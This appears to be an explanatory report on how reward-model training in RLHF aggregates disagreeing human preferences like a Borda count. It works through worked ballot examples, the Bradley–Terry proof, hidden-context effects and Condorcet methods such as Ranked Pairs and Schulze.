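# Borda-like rules for aggregating preferences in AI training: duplicate options, strategic ranking and disagreement

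## What are positional scoring rules, and what do they aggregate when a model is trained?

A positional scoring rule combines several people's rankings into one. Each option earns a fixed number of points for its place on each ballot, and the rule orders the options by their totals. The Formula One championship works this way, with each race treated as a ballot. Since 2010, a win has earned 25 points, second place 18 and third place 15. The best-known example in voting theory is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Its points fall by exactly one from each place to the next, so it orders the options by average rank.

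Positional scoring rules belong to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn conflicting individual preferences into a collective decision. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models on people's judgments, and people disagree. Any method that combines conflicting judgments into one training target works as a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that analyzes training this way, including the finding that the standard procedure behaves much like the Borda count.

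In this report, an "option" is either an answer from a model or a statement about how a model should behave. A "participant" is whoever ranks or compares options for training, usually a person but sometimes another model.

### Comparing a model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text. The developer gives it a prompt, collects two or more answers, and asks an annotator which is best. These answers are the options, and they differ for each prompt. Some developers ask for a ranking of several answers and then split it into pairs, so a ranking of four answers yields six comparisons.

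Next the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r(y)$ and $r(y')$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of $\log(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))})$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y^-$ is the other one. The score $r(y)$ doesn't depend on who made the choice. If two annotators choose different answers from the same pair, they push the same two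 scores in opposite directions, and the reward model ends up with scores somewhere in between.

The last step trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues point out that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability from one answer to the other. Training can therefore amplify an error in the reward model's ordering of answers.

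Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) groups them as direct alignment algorithms, which descend from direct preference optimization (DPO). The training data are still judgments that one answer is better than another.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta described collecting over a million such judgments, in the form of comparisons from people who applied its written guidelines. The reward models in *RightDiff* (2026) were trained on about 109,000 pairs from four public sources, and the word "participant" must be read broadly to cover two of them. One contains professional annotators' verdicts and their written reasons. The other pairs working computer programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs, so the "preference" for the working copy comes from how someone built the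 pair rather than from anyone's opinion.

Human judges are typically crowdworkers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), though ChatGPT also asks its users to choose between two answers. The same paper gives an agreement rate of 63% among annotators at the AI company Anthropic, compared with the 50% that coin-flipping would produce.

How a developer treats that disagreement depends on whom the annotators are supposed to represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Annotators in that project stood in for the researchers, so dissent looked like error. By contrast,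 Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people from five countries to see how preferences vary, and found that they vary widely. They then released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Which voting rule a training procedure implements matters much more for data like theirs than for data from annotators whom a developer picked for agreeing.

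### Ranking statements about behaviour

Participants can also judge general statements, such as "the model should present arguments on both sides". In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles called the constitution. A separate model then uses some of the principles to judge two answers to a prompt, and its judgments go into training the reward model. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe that this leaves open who gets a say in the constitution and how to combine their proposals. If people vote on candidate principles, the principles are the options and the voters are the participants.

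Principles that people have voted on as options can also be treated as voters when the model has to answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest ranking the possible answers separately by each principle, such as honesty or kindness, and combining the rankings with a voting rule.

OpenAI has collected both rankings and scores from the same people. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 participants in 19 countries each looked at five to twenty prompts on which reasonable people differ. For every prompt, they ranked four candidate answers and explained their choice. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and used the mismatches to propose changes to it. The participants also scored criteria for a good answer, on a scale that *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes as running from −10 (avoid this)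 to 10 (do this).

Ratings of that sort record strength of preference, which a ranking leaves out. Someone who slightly prefers the first answer to the second gives the same ranking as someone who hates the second.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three answers to each prompt they saw. Hitzig and colleagues combined these into a single crowd ranking by averaging each answer's position across people and sorting the answers by that average. This gives the Borda order, though they did not call it that.

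### Points for places

Suppose each participant ranks $m$ options from best to worst, without ties. A positional scoring rule is fully described by its vector of points $(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_m)$, where $s_1$ goes to the option in first place, $s_2$ to the one in second place, and so on. The points never rise as one moves down the ballot, and first place earns more than last. If participant $i$ puts option $a$ in place $r_i(a)$, the total for $a$ is

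$$S(a) = \sum_i s_{r_i(a)}$$

and the highest total wins. *Optimal Voting* (2026) lists the classic vectors:

- Plurality: $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. Only first places count.
- Anti-plurality, or veto: $(1, \ldots, 1, 0)$. Every place but the last earns the same.
- Borda: $(m-1, m-2, \ldots, 0)$. Each step down costs one point.

In *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, Bredereck, Boehmer and Peters distinguish positional scoring rules by whether they depend on how often an option comes top, how often it comes bottom, or its average rank.

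The order depends only on the relative sizes of the steps between entries in the vector, so adding the same number to every entry, or multiplying every entry by the same positive number, does not change it. Anti-plurality can therefore also use $(0, \ldots, 0, -1)$, as it does in the documentation of the software library pref_voting.

Different positional scoring rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. *Positional Scoring Rules*, from pref_voting, gives an example with ten participants and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Three participants rank them X, Z, Y; two rank them X, Y, Z; one ranks them Z, Y, X; and four rank them Y, Z, X. X wins under plurality because it has the most first places, with five. Z wins under anti-plurality because it has the fewest last places, with two against three for Y and five for X. Y wins under Borda, with 11 points against 10 for X and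 9 for Z.

### Average rank and pairwise wins

The Borda total has two other forms, and the second explains why the rule turns up in model training at all.

When every participant ranks all $m$ options, the Borda rule gives an option $m - r$ points for each participant who ranks it in place $r$. Its average points per participant are therefore $m$ minus its average rank, so an option with a better average rank always has a higher Borda score.

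For the second, note that $m - r$ is also the number of options below it on that ballot. Each point is thus one win in a two-way contest: this participant puts this option above that one. One can count those wins ballot by ballot, or take each rival in turn and count the participants who prefer the option to it. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, writes the two counts as one equation:

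$$\text{Borda}(a) = \sum_i \left|\{b : a \succ_i b\}\right| = \sum_{b \neq a} \left|\{i : a \succ_i b\}\right|$$

Dividing by the number of participants turns the right-hand side into a sum of win shares, one for each rival. Dividing again by $m-1$, the number of rivals, gives the average win rate, which is the chance that a randomly chosen participant prefers the option to a randomly chosen rival.

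The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calculates Borda scores from both ranking positions and head-to-head comparisons, using an election with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate B has seven first places, nine seconds and five thirds, worth (7 × 3) + (9 × 2) + (5 × 1) = 44 points. Head to head, 13 voters prefer B to A, 10 prefer B to C and all 21 prefer B to D, which also adds up to 44.

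So a Borda score doesn't require complete rankings. Annotators who have each seen only two answers can supply the necessary data, as long as their comparisons together cover the pairs fairly. Plurality, however, depends on which option each participant ranks first, and pairwise counts can't reveal that. For example, if one participant ranks X, Y, Z and another ranks Z, Y, X, every pair of options splits one to one. If they instead rank Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, every pair still splits one to one, but the first places have moved from X and Z to Y and Z. A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons therefore couldn't run a plurality vote on them.

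For reward models, Halpern and colleagues define an answer's Borda score as its win rate against an answer drawn at random from those used in the comparisons. Wins over answers that are drawn more often count for more, and if every answer is equally likely to be drawn, the scores give the ordinary Borda order.

### Five ballots

Most of what follows uses an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), in which five people rank the colours blue (B), red (R) and green (G). The colours can stand for three answers to a prompt or three proposed principles.

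- Three participants rank B, R, G.
- Two participants rank R, G, B.

With three options the Borda vector is (2, 1, 0).

| Option | First places | Second places | Third places | Borda total | Average rank | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1.6 | 70% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 60% |
| G | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 20% |

R wins, although three of the five participants put B first. The pairwise form gives the same totals. Two participants prefer R to B and all five prefer R to G, so R scores 7. Three prefer B to R and three prefer B to G, so B scores 6.

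The outcome depends on how many points second place earns. If first place earns one point, second place $s$ points and last place none, R scores $2 + 3s$ and B scores 3, so R wins whenever $s$ is more than a third. Borda sets $s$ at a half and elects R. Plurality sets it at zero and elects B, while anti-plurality sets it at one and elects R by 5 points to 3.

The majority margin of one option over another is the number of participants who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. In these ballots, B has a margin of 1 over both R and G (three against two), and R has a margin of 5 over G. A Condorcet winner, named after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet, is an option with a positive margin over every other option. Here that is B, but some sets of ballots have no Condorcet winner. For example, if three people submit the rankings R, B, G; G, R, B; and B, G, R, then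 majorities prefer R to B, B to G, and G to R.

Clones are options that every participant ranks next to each other. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) defines a pair of clones as two options whose places differ by one on every ballot. In the five ballots, R and G are clones because nobody ranks B between them, but B and R are not, because two participants rank G between them. Clones don't have to be nearly indistinguishable, and here all five participants prefer R to G.

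The definition comes from the economist Nicolaus Tideman, who in 1987 called a set of options clones if no voter ranks another option between two of them. Conitzer and colleagues contrast it with a 1996 definition that they call more liberal, which depends only on majority preferences. According to *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025), the two differ only when one starts from majority results alone. For full ballots, the 1996 paper's definition is the same as Tideman's.

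### What can distort the totals

Near-copies of an existing answer can distort a Borda-like total, because each copy is one more rival for other answers to beat or lose to. Participants can also distort it by ranking an option lower than they sincerely would, in order to hurt its chances. Low agreement causes trouble even without duplicates or insincere rankings, because a single ordering then has to overrule many participants, and rankings do not show how much each of them minds.

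The average also hides the level of consensus, which is how closely participants agree on where an option ranks. It measures only mean support, or how high the option ranks overall. On the five ballots, R is always ranked first or second, and G is always second or third, so participants agree about G as closely as they do about R, even though they all rank G below R. B's average rank is close to R's, but there is less consensus about B, because three participants rank it first and two rank it last.

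## Why does training a reward model rank answers like a Borda count?

Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on collected comparisons produces a reward model that ranks answers in Borda order, even though the developer never codes in a Borda count. The ranking matches Borda exactly only under two idealizations, which Halpern and colleagues set out for a single prompt. First, the developer knows what share $P(y \succ y')$ of the population prefers each answer $y$ to each other answer $y'$, as unlimited comparisons would reveal. Second, each answer can take any score, regardless of the scores of other answers.

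Write $D$ for the distribution from which the developer draws answers to compare, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss then becomes an average over the population:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]$$

Suppose $r^*$ minimizes this loss and all its scores are finite. Then, by the theorem, for any two answers $y$ and $y'$ that $D$ can produce, $r^*(y) > r^*(y')$ exactly when $y$ has the higher average win rate against answers drawn from $D$.

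### The proof

Start with the derivative of the loss with respect to one answer's score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every answer. Since $D(y)$ is positive, the expectation itself must be zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\big]$$

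The left side is the answer's average win rate in the data, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for it. Replacing $r^*(y)$ on the right with a variable $t$ gives a function $f(t)$, which is the same for every answer and increases with $t$ because each of its terms does. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when its observed win rate is higher.

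The training steps help explain the equation. After each comparison, gradient descent raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the opposite outcome. The scores therefore move nineteen times as far when the model gave the winner a 5% chance as when it gave the winner 95%. They settle once the increases and decreases to each answer's score cancel out across all its comparisons. Because each answer has only one score for all those comparisons, the changes can stay far out of balance within every pair.

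In the earlier example of five ballots, three participants rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. If the developer draws the three colours equally often, minimizing the loss gives green a score of 0, blue 1.24 and red 1.55.

| Pair | Share in the ballots | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| R over B | 40% | 58% |
| R over G | 100% | 82% |
| B over G | 60% | 78% |

The fit is off by about 18 percentage points on every pair, and it puts red ahead of blue even though a majority prefers blue. But each option's average over its two contests is the same in both columns, at 70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green.

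The condition about finite scores matters when one answer beats all others on every ballot, because the loss then keeps falling as that answer's score grows. Adding a penalty on the squares of the scores keeps them finite. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with this penalty, when all answers count equally, an answer's observed win rate equals its fitted win rate plus a multiple of its score. That sum still rises with the score, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

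### From chess ratings to reward models

The equation is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, according to *Systemic Testing on Bradley-Terry Model against Nonlinear Ranking Hierarchy*. Halpern and colleagues find the equality of observed and fitted win rates in Zermelo's paper, in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, and in three more by 1983. These authors all assumed that the model generated the results. Under that assumption, an option with a higher true score beats a lower one by majority and also has a higher average win rate, so voting rules would mostly produce the same ranking. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), came closest to the theorem in its present form.

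Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF, where the assumption usually fails. Their term for the reason is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. Who the annotator is counts as hidden context, and so does the instruction the annotator was following. Write $z$ for the hidden context. The reward model has access only to

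$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big]$$

where $u(a,z)$ is the utility of option $a$ in context $z$, and a tie counts as half a win. Fitting one score per option then averages over $z$ by the Borda count, whatever $z$ happens to be.

They also show that Borda is the only positional scoring rule whose results can be computed from pairwise shares alone; plurality and the others need more information. A method that learns only from pairwise shares must therefore implement either Borda or a rule outside this family, such as a Condorcet method.

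### What averaging over hidden context does

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company training a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, while the rest may depend on the grant to afford college. The reward model isn't given customers' incomes, so it learns to score the information low.

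With only two options, Borda is simply a majority vote, and one might conclude that reward models side with majorities. A second example rules that out. Here are the utilities of three options for three groups of participants:

| Share of participants | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Option A has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It also beats each rival by 60% to 40%. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, so B's average win rate is 65% against 60% for A, and the reward model ranks B first and A second.

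This is because each participant contributes to an option's Borda score only the percentile at which the option stands among that participant's own utilities. For the first group, A's utility could be 10 or 10,000 and its contribution would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues see both a drawback and a benefit in this. It gives too little weight to the students who need the grant, but a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

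The Borda order provably matches the order by average utility when each option's utility varies around its average in the same way, independently of the other options, and the variation is reasonably well behaved. In general, though, no method can recover average utilities from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone gives option A a utility of 0. In one population, half the participants give B a 3 and half give it −1; in another, half give it a 1 and half give it −3. Both populations split evenly between A and B, yet B has the higher average in the first and A in the second. Training on numerical ratings avoids this problem. If participants report their utilities and the model minimizes squared error, its score for each option converges to the average rating.

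To check the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a model to artificial data. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 had utility $a$ for everyone, while one above 0.8 had utility $2a$ for half the population and 0 for the other half. Average utility therefore rises steadily with $a$, but the average win rate drops from about 90% just below 0.8 to about 45% just above it, because half the population puts the higher options last. The learned scores closely followed the win rate.

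### Two instructions, one reward model

Their larger experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators judged some pairs of replies by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. When a reward model is trained on both kinds of judgment, its training data doesn't include which criterion the annotators used for each pair.

With the original data, the reward model learned to tell from the prompt which standard to apply, because most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while people had written most of those in the harmlessness part to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the human annotator, it agreed with the human 63% of the time.

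They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as a reward model on each part and on the combined data. They tested the resulting models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful reply.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
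| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model prefers the harmful reply in a quarter of the pairs, as one would expect if being very helpful can make up for being harmful. This result doesn't specifically support Borda, because almost any way of averaging the two standards would give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%. The artificial data provide a much more direct test of the Borda claim. The researchers measured only which reply the reward models scored higher, and didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

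Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A developer can judge replies by the low end of their range, which penalizes replies that do well under one instruction and badly under the other. In the better of two versions, judging by the 1st percentile cut the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

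### The sampled answers are part of the rule

An election's candidates are fixed before anyone votes, but a reward model is fitted to whatever answers the developer happened to sample. Its ranking can depend on how often each answer is sampled, because the distribution $D$ appears on both sides of the fitted win-rate equation. On the five ballots, red loses to blue head to head but beats green more reliably than blue does, so red scores above blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn.

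No participant has any say over $D$. A language model usually writes the answers, so the kinds of answers it tends to write affect how much each comparison counts. Procaccia and colleagues note that the resulting datasets may not be balanced in either questions or answers, because crowdworkers at Anthropic could talk to the model about any topic and some generated answers are more alike than others. The section on duplicate options covers how this affects the ranking.

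The theorem also requires the developer to draw both answers in a pair independently from the same $D$. If strong answers are mostly compared with other strong answers, setting the derivative to zero still makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins against the opponents it faced. But those opponents now differ between answers, so the function $f$ is no longer the same for all of them, and the last step of the proof fails. The scores then account for the strength of opponents, as chess ratings do, and may not follow the order of raw win rates. For example, an answer that won 80% of its comparisons against weak rivals can score below one that won 60% against strong rivals.

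### From reward to trained policy

The reward model's order matters because the language model then trains on it. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to the prompt. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting model. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty instead, so that a larger value means the reverse.) If training could adjust every answer's probability freely, the best choice would be

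$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

To see why, define $\pi^*$ by this formula and rearrange: the objective equals a constant minus $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Training thus multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the answers with the highest Borda scores gain the most probability relative to where they started. The final probabilities may not follow the Borda order, however. For example, with the scores from the five ballots and $\beta = 1$, a model that starts out answering blue 70% of the time, red 20% and green 10% will, after training, answer blue 70% of the time, red 27% and green 3%.

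With a weak penalty, the scores largely determine how often the trained model gives each answer. If the starting model gives all three colours equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the trained model answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. At $\beta = 10$, where the penalty is weaker, it answers red about 95% of the time and blue less than 5%.

Direct preference optimization uses the same formula in reverse. It treats the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, divided by $\beta$, as the score and puts that into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the theorem also applies under the same idealizations. However, developers commonly replace the annotators' split on each pair with a single majority label before fitting, which changes the rule to the Copeland rule, a Condorcet method.

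### When one formula has to score every answer

If every participant prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher on every ballot and so has a higher Borda score. A reward model that can score each answer freely therefore always gives it a higher reward. This property is called unanimity, or Pareto optimality.

Real reward models can't set scores freely, because they must also score answers that nobody has compared. In the simplest realistic case, a frozen language model's internal representation of an answer $y$ serves as a list of numbers, or features, $\phi(y)$. Training chooses only a list of weights $\theta$, and the reward is the weighted sum $r(y) = \langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle$. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. The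 reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can't produce four of the six possible rankings.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that minimizing the loss can produce a reward model that ranks an answer below one that every participant likes less, even though other weights would respect every unanimous preference. Such weights always exist in their model because a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each participant's ranking. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses, even when the developer has complete rankings from everyone. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in the proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

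For the mechanism, the clearest account is a small example from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. With numbers filled in, it has one participant and three answers with two features each:

- $a$ has features (1, 0).
- $b$ has features (0, 0).
- $c$ has features (−0.01, 0.01).

The participant weights the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 1. This makes $a$ worth 0.5, $b$ worth 0 and $c$ worth 0.005, so the participant prefers $a$ to $c$ and $c$ to $b$. We then fit $\theta$ with its length restricted to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve $a$, which is far from $b$ and $c$ along the first feature, so putting weight on that feature reduces the loss on both comparisons. Answers $b$ and $c$ are so close that their order hardly affects the loss. The best $\theta$ therefore puts nearly all its weight on the first feature, which gives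 $c$ a score of about −0.01 and places it below $b$, even though the only participant prefers $c$ to $b$.

Ordinary training doesn't fix the length of $\theta$, but disagreement has a similar effect. When some participants prefer $a$ to $b$ and others prefer $b$ to $a$, the loss penalizes a large gap in either direction. If enough pairs are disputed, large weights generally increase the loss, which leaves the fit with a limited "budget", as Hollender and Kraiczy put it. Training uses this budget on comparisons that are frequent or that involve very different answers, and may leave none for a unanimous preference between two similar answers.

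More flexible formulas can still fail in this way if their flexibility has a fixed limit. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomials of any fixed degree $d$, using three participants and $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which means four answers for a linear reward and eight for a quadratic one. They also show it for small neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on the size of the weights. Changing the data works better. If the differences between compared answers have the same length and point in all directions equally often, a linear reward respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, although it can still go against majorities.

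These proofs don't show how often production reward models make such mistakes. They fix the formula first and then build a set of answers on which it fails, while developers usually train the whole network, not just the last layer. Some evidence comes from real preferences, though it concerns linear rewards. On a dataset that records each annotator's judgments, Nasipuri and colleagues compared the usual linear Bradley–Terry fit with a method that directly penalizes breaches of unanimous and majority preferences. Their method produced 16% fewer breaches in total, so another linear reward could avoid some of the usual fit's errors.

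Unanimity is also rare when there are many annotators. The result matters more when the voters are a handful of principles, as in constitutional AI. A reward model could then score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### When each answer appears only once

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, and most datasets fall far short of this. In the Anthropic data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, each conversation comes with two candidate replies and one label, so there is no disagreement about that pair to average. A model that could give each reply any score would push the winner's score up and the loser's down without limit, based on that one label.

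Counting wins gives a natural ranking when every pair of answers is compared many times, as *Moment Estimation in Paired Comparison Models with a Growing Number of Subjects* explains, but the counts become unreliable when comparisons are few and uneven. Fitting a model helps because it accounts for which answers were compared with each other. This requires a chain of comparisons linking the answers, and two answers that appear only in a single pair have no link to the rest.

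If a reward model averages over people, it does so because it gives similar scores to similar answers across prompts. Suppose 60% of annotators like short answers and 40% like long ones, and each judges different prompts. A reward model that can't tell the annotators or prompts apart does best by scoring short answers slightly higher, so that it predicts a 60% chance that a short answer beats a long one. In effect, people are voting on kinds of answer, and which answers count as the same kind depends on which ones the network treats as similar. The model averages only across judgments it can't tell apart. In the first attempt at the jailbreak experiment, the prompts revealed which instruction applied, so the reward model learned two standards and switched between them.

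A developer who wants the exact Borda order can skip the reward model and average people's rankings, as in the follow-up to OpenAI's *Collective alignment*. The order then depends on the rankings and on which answers people saw, but no longer on which answers the reward model treats as similar.

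## What do Condorcet methods do differently with the same preferences?

A Condorcet method treats every pair of options as a separate majority vote and must pick the Condorcet winner if there is one. The Borda count uses the same pairwise tallies but adds them up, so a big win over one rival can make up for a narrow loss to another. On the five ballots, every Condorcet method therefore picks blue, while the Borda count picks red because of its unanimous win over green.

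Other point values, such as plurality's, would elect blue here. But on a set of 81 ballots that goes back to Condorcet, no point values that fall with each rank elect the option that beats every other one head-to-head.

### Condorcet's 81 ballots

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A is the Condorcet winner. It beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. A positional rule, however, uses only the number of times each option appears in each place:

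| Option | First places | Second places | Third places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 |

A and B have the same number of third places, so those cancel when one total is subtracted from the other:

$$S(B) - S(A) = (39-31)s_1 + (31-39)s_2 = 8(s_1 - s_2)$$

B therefore finishes ahead of A whenever first place earns more points than second. The Borda totals are 109 for B, 101 for A and 33 for C. A and B tie under anti-plurality, which gives first and second place the same number of points. Adding more options at the bottom of every ballot doesn't change the gap between A and B, so the example also covers elections with more than three options.

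B has more first places than A and just as many places in the top two. If an option is in the top k places at least as often as its rival for every k, and more often for some k, it scores higher than its rival under any rule that gives fewer points for each lower rank, even if a majority prefers the rival. Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, examined this conflict between scoring rules and majority preference in general, along with four other voting paradoxes.

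A's one-vote majority over B depends on ballots that should together produce a tie. Thirty of them form a block with ten each of A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Every option takes each place ten times in this block, so a rule that treats options alike should declare a three-way tie. Another block, with one ballot each of A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C, should also produce a three-way tie. Removing both blocks leaves 20 ballots for A, B, C and 28 for B, A, C, which makes B the Condorcet winner by 28 to 20. The Borda order stays the same because each block gave all three options equal points.

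The margins can be wider. In a 100-ballot example from *A 100-voter Condorcet election example* (Smith, 2014), A beats both rivals by 57 to 43, yet removing 66 balanced ballots leaves B ahead of A by 20 to 14. Saari (1999), who developed a theory of all such conflicts for three options, concluded that the Condorcet winner is a seriously flawed standard. A defender of Condorcet can reply that the thirty ballots favor A over B by twenty to ten, and it takes an argument to show that those participants' views about C should cancel that out.

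### Majority cycles

Within that block of thirty, majorities of 20 to 10 prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it can arise even though every participant has a consistent ranking, because a different group makes up each majority. A reward model can't reproduce a cycle, since A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

If no pairwise contest is tied, the absence of a Condorcet winner implies a cycle, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states formally. Every option then loses to some other option, so we can start from any option and keep moving to one that beats it. With finitely many options, this path must eventually return to an option it has already visited. The converse is false, because there can be a cycle among the options that a Condorcet winner beats.

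Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that with just three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers increases. This result assumes a probabilistic model of people's rankings, so it doesn't give the rate of cycles in real annotation data.

A language model can write an enormous number of answers, so it seems unlikely that one summary of the French Revolution would beat all others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues answer this objection with the Smith set, the smallest group of options in which every member beats every option outside it. This set always exists, and it might contain a range of good summaries that beat all the worse ones, while majorities disagree about which good one is best or their preferences form a cycle.

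### Four ways to resolve one cycle

Suppose eleven participants rank the three colours:

- Five rank red, blue, green.
- Four rank blue, green, red.
- Two rank green, red, blue.

Red beats blue by 7 to 4, a margin of 3. Blue beats green by 9 to 2, a margin of 7. Green beats red by 6 to 5, a margin of 1. The Borda count gives blue 13 points, red 12 and green 8, so blue wins.

**Copeland's rule** ranks options by the number of contests they win. Each colour wins one, so all three tie. The rule ignores the size of a win, so it can't separate options in a simple cycle like this one.

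**Ranked Pairs**, Tideman's method, goes through the majority results from largest to smallest and locks in each one unless that would complete a cycle. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) describes it along with other Condorcet methods.

1. Blue over green has the largest margin, so it is locked in.
2. Red over blue comes next. It fits with the result already there, and the order is now red, blue, green.
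3. Green over red would complete a cycle, so the method skips it.

Red wins, followed by blue and green.

The Schulze method compares the strongest chains of wins between each pair of options, where a chain is only as strong as its smallest margin. Red beats blue directly with a strength of 3, while blue's only chain to red runs through green and has a strength of 1, the margin of green's win over red. Red therefore ranks above blue. Red also ranks above green, because its chain through blue has a strength of 3, against 1 for green's direct win. Blue ranks above green because its direct win has a strength of 7, against 1 for green's chain through red. The final order is again red, blue, green.

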